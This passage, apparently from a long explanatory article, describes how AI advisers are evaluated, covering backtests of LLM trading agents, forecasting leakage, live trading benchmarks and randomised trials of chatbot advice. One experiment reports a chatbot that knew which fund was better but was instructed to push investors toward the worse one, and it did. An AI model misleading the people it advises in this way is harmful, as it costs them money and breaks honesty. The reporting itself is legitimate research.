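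To separate skill from exposure, Wang fitted an equation to each run's daily returns:

return above cash = α + β₁·market + β₂·size + β₃·growth + β₄·momentum + error

The four named terms are the daily returns from holding the market, or from favouring small companies, fast-growing ones, or recent winners. Each β measures the agent's exposure to one of these returns, and alpha is the part of the agent's return that the exposures don't explain. An agent with half its money in an index fund and half in cash has a β₁ of 0.5, so if the market beats cash by 12%, the equation attributes about 6 percentage points of the agent's return to market exposure.

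In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a significant alpha, but this is weak evidence that the agents lacked skill, because one year of one agent's trading is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14% a year would have been significant. The average alpha over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents as a group probably added nothing by picking stocks and may have lost a little. The average could still hide one good model among the six.

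Individual decisions provide more data than yearly returns. Half of the 9,101 purchases and sales came out ahead of the index fund over the next five days. Wang then replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill should on average rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents ranked at the 54th. The stocks the agents sold then beat the index fund by 0.32% over five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

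Luck also made it hard to rank the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the codes in a blind run, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Researchers can measure this variation in a replay by running the same model again, whereas a live test gets only one run at each day. More runs won't help with the other kind of luck, because 2022 happened only once.

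### What the agents used

A replay also lets an evaluator change one thing and run the same days again. All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good news, so Wang took the headlines away from two of them. Their returns changed by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Giving them headlines about the wrong company made no measurable difference either. The agents often cited news as a reason for trading, but it didn't help them pick stocks.

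Instructions had a much clearer effect. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or was falling. Its share in stocks dropped by 30.3 points and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points, but its returns didn't measurably improve. This suggests that such an agent could be useful for carrying out a plan its owner already trusts, even if it can't come up with a profitable one.

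These results may not apply to better agents. The models ranged from very small to mid-size, and each worked from a single prompt without tools or a long memory. An agent with its own data or a faster news feed might do better. The three Claude models were also run with only one seed per period.

The choice of stocks is another limitation. Wang used 56 of today's largest US companies, but an investor in 2020 couldn't have known which companies those would be. Holding equal amounts of all 56 returned 40.1% that year, against 17.2% for the index fund. The results also don't cover small companies, whose prices react more slowly to news. Wang tested only three periods, though another backtest, FINSABER, covers two decades.

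### Freezing the web for forecasters

The same method works for forecasts of elections, wars and other events, but it needs far more than a file of prices. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* illustrates the difficulty with the New York mayoral election of November 2025, which Zohran Mamdani won. If a model's training data ends in July 2025, it doesn't include the result. But a good forecast would involve looking up the candidates, and a search of today's web would immediately show who won.

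Limiting a search engine to older pages doesn't reliably keep out later information. Publishers update articles without changing the date, and the search engine's choice of results or previews may reveal what happened later. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo, and its findings support using saved copies of pages instead.

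FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, saves those copies before the event. Its agents research each question while the outcome is still unknown, and it stores the 10,000 to 20,000 web pages they find per question. Later agents can search this collection but have no access to the internet. The first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and a second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages. Replays therefore take more work and storage than they first appear to. A new forecaster is also limited to the pages that earlier agents found.

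Some researchers use existing archives, so they can choose the questions afterwards. *FutureSim* (2026) gives agents about 7 million news articles, then releases another 244,000 over 88 simulated days so that they can revise their forecasts as news arrives. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed copy of public Reddit posts, although a real forecaster would read more than Reddit. It compares each forecast with the price on the prediction market Polymarket on the same date, which is a good comparison because the traders couldn't see the future either.

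Others keep the live web and try to filter it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

- a date filter on the search engine
- a second model that reads the results and removes any that contain later information
- date limits on the agent's other tools
- a block on the websites that announce the answers

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) also puts a filter between the agent and the web. This lets agents research more freely than a saved collection does, but the filter has to catch every leak of later information, whereas the collection can't contain anything from after the day it was saved.

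Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combine an archive with filtered live search. They tested agents built on eight models with 287 questions, and all eight were more accurate when they could look things up. On the 54 questions that Polymarket also covered, the best three did slightly better than the market. The sample is small, though, and a little leaked information could produce a small advantage.

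Looking things up helped these forecasters, but headlines didn't help the trading agents. The results are compatible because learning what everyone else already knows makes a forecaster more accurate, but a trader makes money only by knowing something the price doesn't yet reflect.

### When following the advice changes the outcome

All of these tests assume that the adviser's choices would not have changed what happened. Wang's replay uses historical stock prices, which assumes that the agent's own orders would have barely moved them. That is reasonable for one person with $100,000. The replay's charge for moving the price is the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily trading. For a stock with 2% daily volatility and $1 billion in daily trading, a $10,000 order moves the price by about 0.6 basis points, which costs 63 cents.

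A popular AI adviser might give the same recommendation to 10,000 people. Together they would order $100 million of the stock, and the same formula gives a cost of 63 basis points, or $63 each. That is about twice what the headline rule appeared to earn in the flawed backtest. Wang's software wouldn't allow an order that large, because it caps each order at 1% of a stock's average daily trading.

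Advice to the public moves stock prices. Schuster describes a study of *Wall $treet Week*, an American television programme, in 1983 and 1984. The stocks it recommended gained an extra 0.7% on the next trading day and lost it a day later. After a year they were up 8.95%, while the market was up 13.05%. Recommendations on the website Motley Fool moved prices by more than 3% in a day, and small companies' share prices tend to move most.

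A replay of an AI adviser uses prices from a time when nobody was following it, so the replay leaves out any effect that followers' purchases would have had on those prices. Cowles had less of this problem because the services he studied had real readers, and the prices he collected already reflected what those readers bought.

Outside finance, advice often matters because it changes the outcome. For example, a leak stops because someone calls a plumber. If a homeowner's records show only that they waited, anyone replaying the decision has to guess how calling a plumber would have turned out.

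## The view that only live records count

A live test, unlike a replay, can completely rule out that the adviser already knew the answer, because tomorrow's prices aren't yet in any training data, news archive or search index. People who accept only live records also value the log, because if an outside party holds a time-stamped copy of each recommendation before its outcome exists, nobody can later delete the bad ones or reinterpret the vague ones.

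*Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that models have different training cutoffs, so the same backtest can favour one over another. DeepSeek-V3's data, for example, ran to July 2024, nine months later than GPT-4o's. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) adds that researchers have only a short time to record how today's models respond to today's news, and nobody can recreate that record afterwards.

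The protection depends on who keeps the log. A dated spreadsheet on the developer's own computer proves little to anyone else because the developer could edit it, whereas trades recorded on a public blockchain are very hard to alter.

### How a live test works

Li and colleagues built a live test called DeepFund, in which each model manages an imaginary $100,000. Every trading day, the software collects share prices, company news, policy news and reports of insiders' share dealing. The model first plays four analysts, who each rate a stock bullish, bearish or neutral, and then a portfolio manager, who decides what to buy and sell. The software stores each decision and values the portfolio at market prices.

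Nine models traded five stocks for 24 trading days in March and April 2025, when a US tariff announcement shook the market. Only Grok 3 mini made money, gaining 1.1%, while the others lost between 1.9% and 8.1%. Seven of the nine beat the S&P 500, which fell 6.91%, but eight did worse than the buy-and-hold return that Li and colleagues calculated for each model.

Grok began with about 60% of its money in cash, which helps when prices fall. It made 21 decisions to buy or sell Apple shares, and the price moved in its favour after 12 of them. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about a third of the time.

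*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model received its holdings, the latest prices and recent news, then chose what percentage of its money to put into cash and each of 15 large US stocks. It did the same with a separate portfolio of ten Polymarket questions. The trades were again imaginary, at live prices.

All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 earned the most on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket. Across the models, Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated, so a good record in one market was no reason to trust a model in the other.

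Yu and colleagues also compared the models' returns with their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the chatbot reply they prefer. The correlation was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. This is one of the few direct comparisons between judged quality and results, but it is rough, because the votes were about general conversation and, with only 21 models, even −0.38 could be due to chance.

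Yu and colleagues also recalculated the returns as if followers had acted several days late. If the daily advice contains useful information, following it late should cost money. It cost about 2% on Polymarket, but on stocks a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03%. The researchers conclude that the agents weren't guessing at random, but the stock result suggests that the agents' daily changes were worth very little.

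### Stock picks logged every day

For *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan have collected stock recommendations from several models every day since August 2025. Some prompts ask for a portfolio to beat the market over the next year, and others ask the model to manage an existing one. According to Altiorem's summary, the picks beat the S&P 500 by 1.75% over six months, a statistically significant difference. Against similar companies, their advantage was 0.64%, which was not significant.

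The models mostly picked large technology companies that were already doing well. ChatGPT 5.0 put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia, and semiconductor companies made up 41% of the AI portfolios on average. Without instructions about risk, the models chose stocks with an average market exposure of 1.6, so a 5% fall in the market would typically cost a follower about 8%. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) reports that the recommended companies received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. Followers made money, but they could have made about as much from similar stocks chosen without a chatbot.

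Chen and Pu got a much better result. Every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, their model searched the web and scored about 1,000 large US companies from −5 to +5. They calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-scoring stocks when the market opened and selling them at the next day's opening. This strategy gained about 50% in nine months, against 26% for an index of all the companies. Its alpha was 18.4 basis points a day, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 33, and trading costs would have used up less than a tenth of it.

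An alpha of 18.4 basis points a day is about 46% a year, far more than most professional funds earn, so some caution is sensible. The advantage shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more than the top 20 stocks, and the lowest-scoring stocks did no worse than the market. If they chose 20 after seeing the results, the interval is too narrow. Their rule is now public, though, so its performance after January 2026 is a fairer test.

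### Two fleets of trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents that members of the public set up and instructed. The records come from two systems that the researchers' own company ran for 21 and 69 days within about six months.

In the first, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent in each one traded 12 memecoins, a type of highly speculative token. The median account ended with about 49% of its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. The contest's design made losses likely because each trade cost 2.3%. Trading the whole balance 30 times would have used up half the money even if prices had never moved.

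The second fleet, from June to August 2026, traded contracts that let people bet on prices with borrowed money. Most accounts held an imaginary $10,000. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with human traders on the same exchange:

| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts ahead over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Purchases that bet on a rise | 78% | 60% |

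The human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may have been better than average. But the agents lost money in absolute terms, about $217,000 by late July, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulated accounts left out some of the costs of real trading, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

Running real agents also revealed problems that replaying old prices would have missed. On 1 March, 1,544 of the agents in the first fleet bought the same memecoin within an hour. In the second fleet, a software limit left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic stop orders during one 48-hour period. One agent made 31 of its 32 trades under instructions that its owner had deleted.

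The researchers used live data but still made errors of analysis. They retracted three of their earlier findings, including an apparent trading advantage that came from faulty timestamps.

### Twenty years of hedge funds

The longest record comes from hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, examined 7,896 US funds with data from 2005 to 2024. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and trading signals. Most of that period came before modern chatbots, so the results are mainly about older kinds of machine learning.

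*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (NBER, 2026) reports that AI-driven funds beat other funds by about 50 basis points a month before 2017, but that their advantage after that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because good firms might be more likely to adopt AI, the paper also compares AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same firm. In that comparison, the AI-driven funds were ahead by about 35 basis points a month, or a little over 4% a year.

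This is good evidence that AI strategies made money for a time. It's also a problem for anyone who wants to see a long live record before trusting an adviser. An investor who waited until 2017 would have seen more than a decade of good results, then bought just as the advantage disappeared. The funds that adopted AI early lost their advantage too.

### Chatbots with a human supervisor

A more encouraging live result comes from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in Spain's main share index at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. They then calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring stocks and betting against the five lowest. They tried three ways of asking:

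| Method | Average monthly return above the index | Correct predictions of which stocks would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions, with a person correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The result for simple questions was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which fits what Carlin and his co-authors found. The supervised result is impressive at first sight, as 3.04% a month compounds to about 43% a year. But there are several reasons to doubt that supervised chatbots can beat the market by anything like that much:

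- There were only ten months of results, and supervision didn't increase the share of correct predictions.
- The detailed instructions listed 12 financial measures and told the chatbots how to weight them. A spreadsheet using the same formula might have done just as well.
- Betting against five stocks cancels out much of the market's movement, so the index isn't a natural comparison.
- Supervised conversations could continue after the first trading day of the month. They were supposed to use only earlier information, but the supervisor could have seen how prices had moved since.

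The last of these can let later information into a live test. A strict test would lock the scores before the market opened and throw out any that arrived late.

### People against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs live contests in which AI bots answer questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals didn't answer, because picking them by their scores on the shared questions would reward luck. It then combines the bots' forecasts and compares the two teams on the shared questions.

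Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome minus the logarithm of the professionals' probability, with the subtraction done before multiplying. If the professionals gave the outcome 50%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, and −0.26 means they gave it 49.9%. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research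 Institute reports a similar result from its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair and applies to live tests in general. Advice about which pension to choose at 30 may take decades to prove good or bad, and no live test of today's models will produce that result in time to be useful.

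### Each day happens only once

*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) argues that live tests are hard to reproduce, because nobody else can run the same test on the same days. LiveTradeBench, for example, can't show how its 21 models would have done in a long market fall.

One reply is that a live test can include many decisions at once. Chen and Pu collected about 155,000 scores in nine months. This helps, but less than it would if the scores were independent, because when the whole market falls, most purchases made that morning lose money together. Barton and colleagues found that treating each trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, so they use the day rather than the trade as the unit of evidence.

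The reason is a standard formula. If an adviser makes m decisions a day, n in total, and the results of any two decisions on the same day have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average result is:

(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here σ² is the variance of a single result. If the decisions were independent, ρ would be zero and the term in square brackets would be 1. For margins of error to be 2.5 times as wide, that term has to be 2.5², or 6.25. Barton and colleagues recorded 6,400 completed trades over 47 days, about 136 a day, so a correlation of only 0.04 is enough. The 6,400 trades would then give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With the same correlation, a million trades a day would give no more information than 25 independent trades a day.

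Parallel decisions should work better for many other kinds of advice. One household's leak has little to do with another's, except after a storm, so 1,000 homeowners who ask about leaks in the same week provide almost 1,000 separate tests.

Wang measured the variation between runs by repeating a replay. A live test can also measure it if the evaluator runs identical copies of an adviser side by side. Barton and colleagues did this and found that agents with the same instructions ended up about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, one setup lost $88, while an identical setup with its schedule shifted by 15 minutes gained $21.

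### When developers replace the model

Developers replace models faster than live tests can judge them. In spring 2025, Li and colleagues tested models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which few people would now choose as advisers. Carlin and his co-authors began with ChatGPT 5.0 and later added 5.2. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk used whichever version of each chatbot was available that month, so their ten-month record for "ChatGPT" covers several different models. Evaluators can keep up by running shorter tests, but luck affects the results of those even more. *PortBench* (2026), for example, includes a live test of six models over 12 trading days.

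Researchers also can't run a live test of a new model over a period that has already passed. If one model gained 5% in the spring and its successor gained 3% in the summer, the difference may only reflect a change in the market.

The best solution is probably to keep the old model running for a while after the new one arrives. Much of the luck then cancels out, because both models are tested on the same days. If each model's daily returns have variance σ² and the two have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, that is a fifth of σ², so an evaluator would need a fifth as many days to measure the gap between the models as to measure either one's average return equally precisely. The comparison shows which model is better, but not whether either is worth following. It also requires the developer to keep the old model available.

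Evaluators can also publish the rules before a test begins, including the baseline, scoring method and end date, and let later models join under the same rules. *NextFund* (2026) does something similar by having models trade in the same markets each quarter, under fixed rules and with the same starting cash. Metaculus has kept the prompt for its own bots nearly unchanged since 2024, and each season it compares outside bots with professional forecasters. Bots from 2024 and 2026 answered different questions, but both were compared with professionals, so their scores are roughly comparable if the professionals haven't become much better or worse.

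Barton and colleagues saved 416 situations that their live agents had faced, so they can put each new model in the same situations and compare it with an old one immediately. In June 2026, they found no significant difference in the quality of three models' decisions. But the test is a replay, and a model trained on data from after June 2026 may know what happened next.

An evaluator could also judge the service rather than the model, much as investors judge a fund whose managers come and go. A record of ChatGPT's monthly advice would show what a user who kept following it would have earned, including the effect of every upgrade. That is useful for judging past advice, but someone deciding whether to follow the next version would have to assume that its advice will be similar to that of earlier versions.

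## The view that people must be compared with and without the advice

A live record leaves out the people who receive the advice. They may describe their problem badly, ignore half the answer, or do something sensible that they would have done anyway. So some evaluators trust only randomised trials.

### When members of the public ask the questions

A chatbot capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, using ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any source they liked.

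When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group on either measure.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often left out important details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. A test that gave the models a full description of each case would have missed the participants' omissions and errors.

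The participants weren't ill, so the experiment measured their decisions, not their health. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or panic and describe it less well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

### Being offered advice and following it

A comparison group is useful only if it resembles the people who get the advice. People who choose to consult a chatbot may be richer, more anxious or more organised than those who don't, and any of these differences could affect their outcomes. Randomisation deals with this because, if a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will on average be alike in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure.

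But researchers can usually randomise only the offer of advice, because they can't force anyone to follow it. Suppose 2,000 homeowners each have a damp patch on the ceiling. Half of them, chosen at random, get a chatbot that tells them to call a plumber. The table shows what the damp costs them on average.

| Type of homeowner | Share of each group | Cost with chatbot | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|
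| Calls a plumber anyway | 40% | $200 | $200 |
| Calls only if the chatbot recommends it | 30% | $400 | $1,000 |
| Never calls | 30% | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| **Everyone** | 100% | **$680** | **$860** |

An evaluator can't tell which type each person is, but can see the averages in the bottom row. The evaluator can also count how many people called a plumber, which is 70% of those with the chatbot and 40% of those without. This is enough to calculate two effects:

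- **The effect of being offered the advice** is $860 − $680, or $180 saved per person. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.
- **The effect of following it** is $180 / (0.70 − 0.40), or $600 saved per person who called because of the chatbot.

The division works because the whole saving came from the 30% whose behaviour changed. It assumes that the chatbot reduces costs only by getting people to call a plumber, and that it doesn't put anyone off calling.

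An insurer thinking of giving the chatbot to all its customers should use the $180 figure, but a homeowner who would normally ignore a damp patch and is willing to follow the chatbot's advice should use the $600 figure.

Without a control group, comparing the people who followed the advice with those who ignored it can mislead. In this example, the chatbot users who called a plumber paid $286 on average and those who didn't paid $1,600. Calling would appear to save $1,314, more than twice the true figure, because the people who never call had worse problems to begin with.

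The same mistake would have been easy to make in a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered follow-up questions about their well-being and about whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

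Among people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, and their well-being improved more than that of people who ignored it, by 0.11 points on a combined score. In the hobby group, which served as the control, 59.5% reported following the suggestions they received, and their well-being improved more than that of the others in the group, by 0.17 points. Without this control group, the 0.11-point difference would look like evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps people who act on suggestions were already ready to make changes, or tend to give researchers favourable answers.

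The randomised comparison showed no lasting benefit. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people had become noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. Without a control group, researchers might have blamed the advice for this.

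Luettgau and colleagues also varied the chatbot's instructions at random. Giving it personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Those users had slightly better well-being at the follow-up, but still no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none, and they don't show that personal advice from a chatbot is useless. The homeowner calculation doesn't work here because the control group followed different advice rather than no advice. Well-being after three weeks also seems a poor measure of some good advice, since a person who starts looking for a better job may feel worse for months before feeling better.

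### Averages that hide gains and losses

An average effect near zero can mean that advice made little difference to anyone, or that it helped some people and harmed others. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found signs of the second among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly assigned some owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and gave the rest a standard business guide.

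The guide was meant to make the comparison fairer. Any offer of help might prompt owners to think harder about their business, or to report better results to please the researchers. Giving both groups something should make these effects similar, so that any remaining difference is due to the AI adviser. The trial therefore compared AI advice with a guide, although earlier research suggests that few people read such guides.

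The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined their revenue and profits into one measure. The AI adviser's average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The researchers had planned in advance to look separately at owners whose businesses were doing better or worse than the median before the trial:

| Earlier performance | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
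|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −10% |
| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The gain among stronger businesses could still be due to chance, but the difference between the stronger and weaker halves was statistically significant. A struggling owner therefore can't conclude from the average that the adviser was harmless.

Otis and colleagues first thought that the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the gap to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out, rather than to differences in their questions or in the advice. If that is right, an expert who read only the chatbot's replies would have had little chance of predicting which owners the advice would help.

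The trial relied on owners to report their own revenue. The typical participant was 26 years old, had a degree and had been in business for a year, so the results may not apply to more experienced owners.

An adviser's instructions can matter as much as who uses it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 acted as investors and the rest as human advisers or banks. Each investor decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six rounds, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index.

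Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value. If an investor puts in x units per round, and a fund charges β per purchase and α at the end, the investor finishes with:

(x − β) · (1 − α) · G

Here G is the growth from the index, which is the same for both funds. Someone who invests 50 units a round ends up with 43.68G from fund A and 42.68G from fund B, so A is better however the index performs. B is better for anyone investing 67 units or more. Investors don't need to predict the market to choose correctly, but the answer isn't obvious.

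The researchers randomly told each adviser which fund to promote. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot described as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid to promote a fund | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without an adviser, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund, which is the baseline for interpreting the other results. If every investor had used a chatbot that promoted the worse fund, the 34.4% who chose the better one might have suggested only that the choice was difficult.

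Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but knowing this made no measurable difference. When Greubel and colleagues neutrally asked the chatbot, GPT-5 mini, which fund was better, it chose correctly 99% of the time, so its bad advice did not come from a mistake about the fees. It would have scored nearly full marks on a test of its knowledge, even though its instructions were leading investors to the worse fund.

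The mistake wasn't expensive, though. For someone investing 100 units a round, the worse fund pays about 2.2% less, so a drop of 29 percentage points in correct choices would cost such investors only about 0.6% on average. With real funds, a small difference in annual fees can add up to much more over 30 years.

### Rare outcomes need very large trials

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads clinicians' notes during each visit and warns them about possible mistakes. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a green signal means everything looks fine, yellow means a small problem and red means a critical one. In one case, the tool prompted a clinician to check the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect.

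*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool than without it. Physicians identified the errors, so these results reflect their judgment of the care, not whether patients recovered.

In the 2026 trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learns something from the tool can't forget it for the next patient. They then counted treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that hadn't cleared up, within 14 days of each visit.

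Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool, and for 94 of the 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The adjustment could reverse the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. A clinic with sicker patients could therefore make either group look worse. Randomising 9,347 patients individually would almost certainly have balanced the groups better than randomising 103 clinicians did. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reports appears only after the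 adjustment.

The larger problem was that so few treatments failed. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients per group, while detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% takes about 73,000, even before allowing for the similarity between patients of the same clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

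The trial did find clear improvements in the clinicians' notes. A panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that such improvements may eventually benefit patients. That is plausible, but the trial's best estimate was only five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the true effect could be zero.

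Clinicians also often did not follow the advice fully. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 19.5% of these warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The trial therefore measured the effect of having the tool, and following its advice more closely might have had a larger effect.

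A trial of this size can yield more information if it measures an outcome that every patient has, such as days of illness or money spent. The researchers did look at spending, although they hadn't planned to. Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient in the AI group, while the language model cost 4 cents per patient.

### Difference-in-differences

Experiments with small sums can't show what people do with their savings. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, for example, 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. But people who risk a few pounds of a researcher's money may not take the same risk with a pension.

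Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can sometimes compare how people change after they start using an adviser with how others change over the same period. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

Measuring each group's change from its own starting point removes lasting differences between the groups, such as one being more cautious. Subtracting the change among people without the advice then removes anything that affected everyone, such as a fall in the market.

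Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, made this comparison on a US wealth-management platform that introduced a chatbot in November 2024. Her data link what investors asked, what the chatbot replied and what they then bought and sold. Investors started using the chatbot at different times, so she could compare those who had started with those who hadn't yet. She found that using it raised the share of money going into index funds, rather than individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points.

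With invented figures that give the same answer, the calculation looks like this:

| | Index-fund share before | Index-fund share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who started using the chatbot | 33% | 43% | +10.0 points |
| Investors who hadn't started yet | 30% | 32.4% | +2.4 points |
| **Difference** | | | **+7.6 points** |

The method assumes that, without the chatbot, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate beforehand. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, reports that they were. The change appeared in the month when people began using the chatbot and was still there nine months later. Gupta supervised Baldinger's research, so his account isn't independent.

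Parallel trends don't rule out every other explanation. For example, a resolution in January to invest more sensibly might lead someone both to start using the chatbot and to buy an index fund in the same week.

A change in the chatbot's instructions provides a better test, because users didn't choose when it happened. In December 2025 the platform instructed the chatbot to recommend specific investments more often, and withdrew the instruction in January. According to Gupta, the share of replies with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18% to 33%, then dropped to 6%. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by the same amount. This is good evidence that the recommendations changed what people bought, although December can be an unusual month for investors because of year-end tax decisions.

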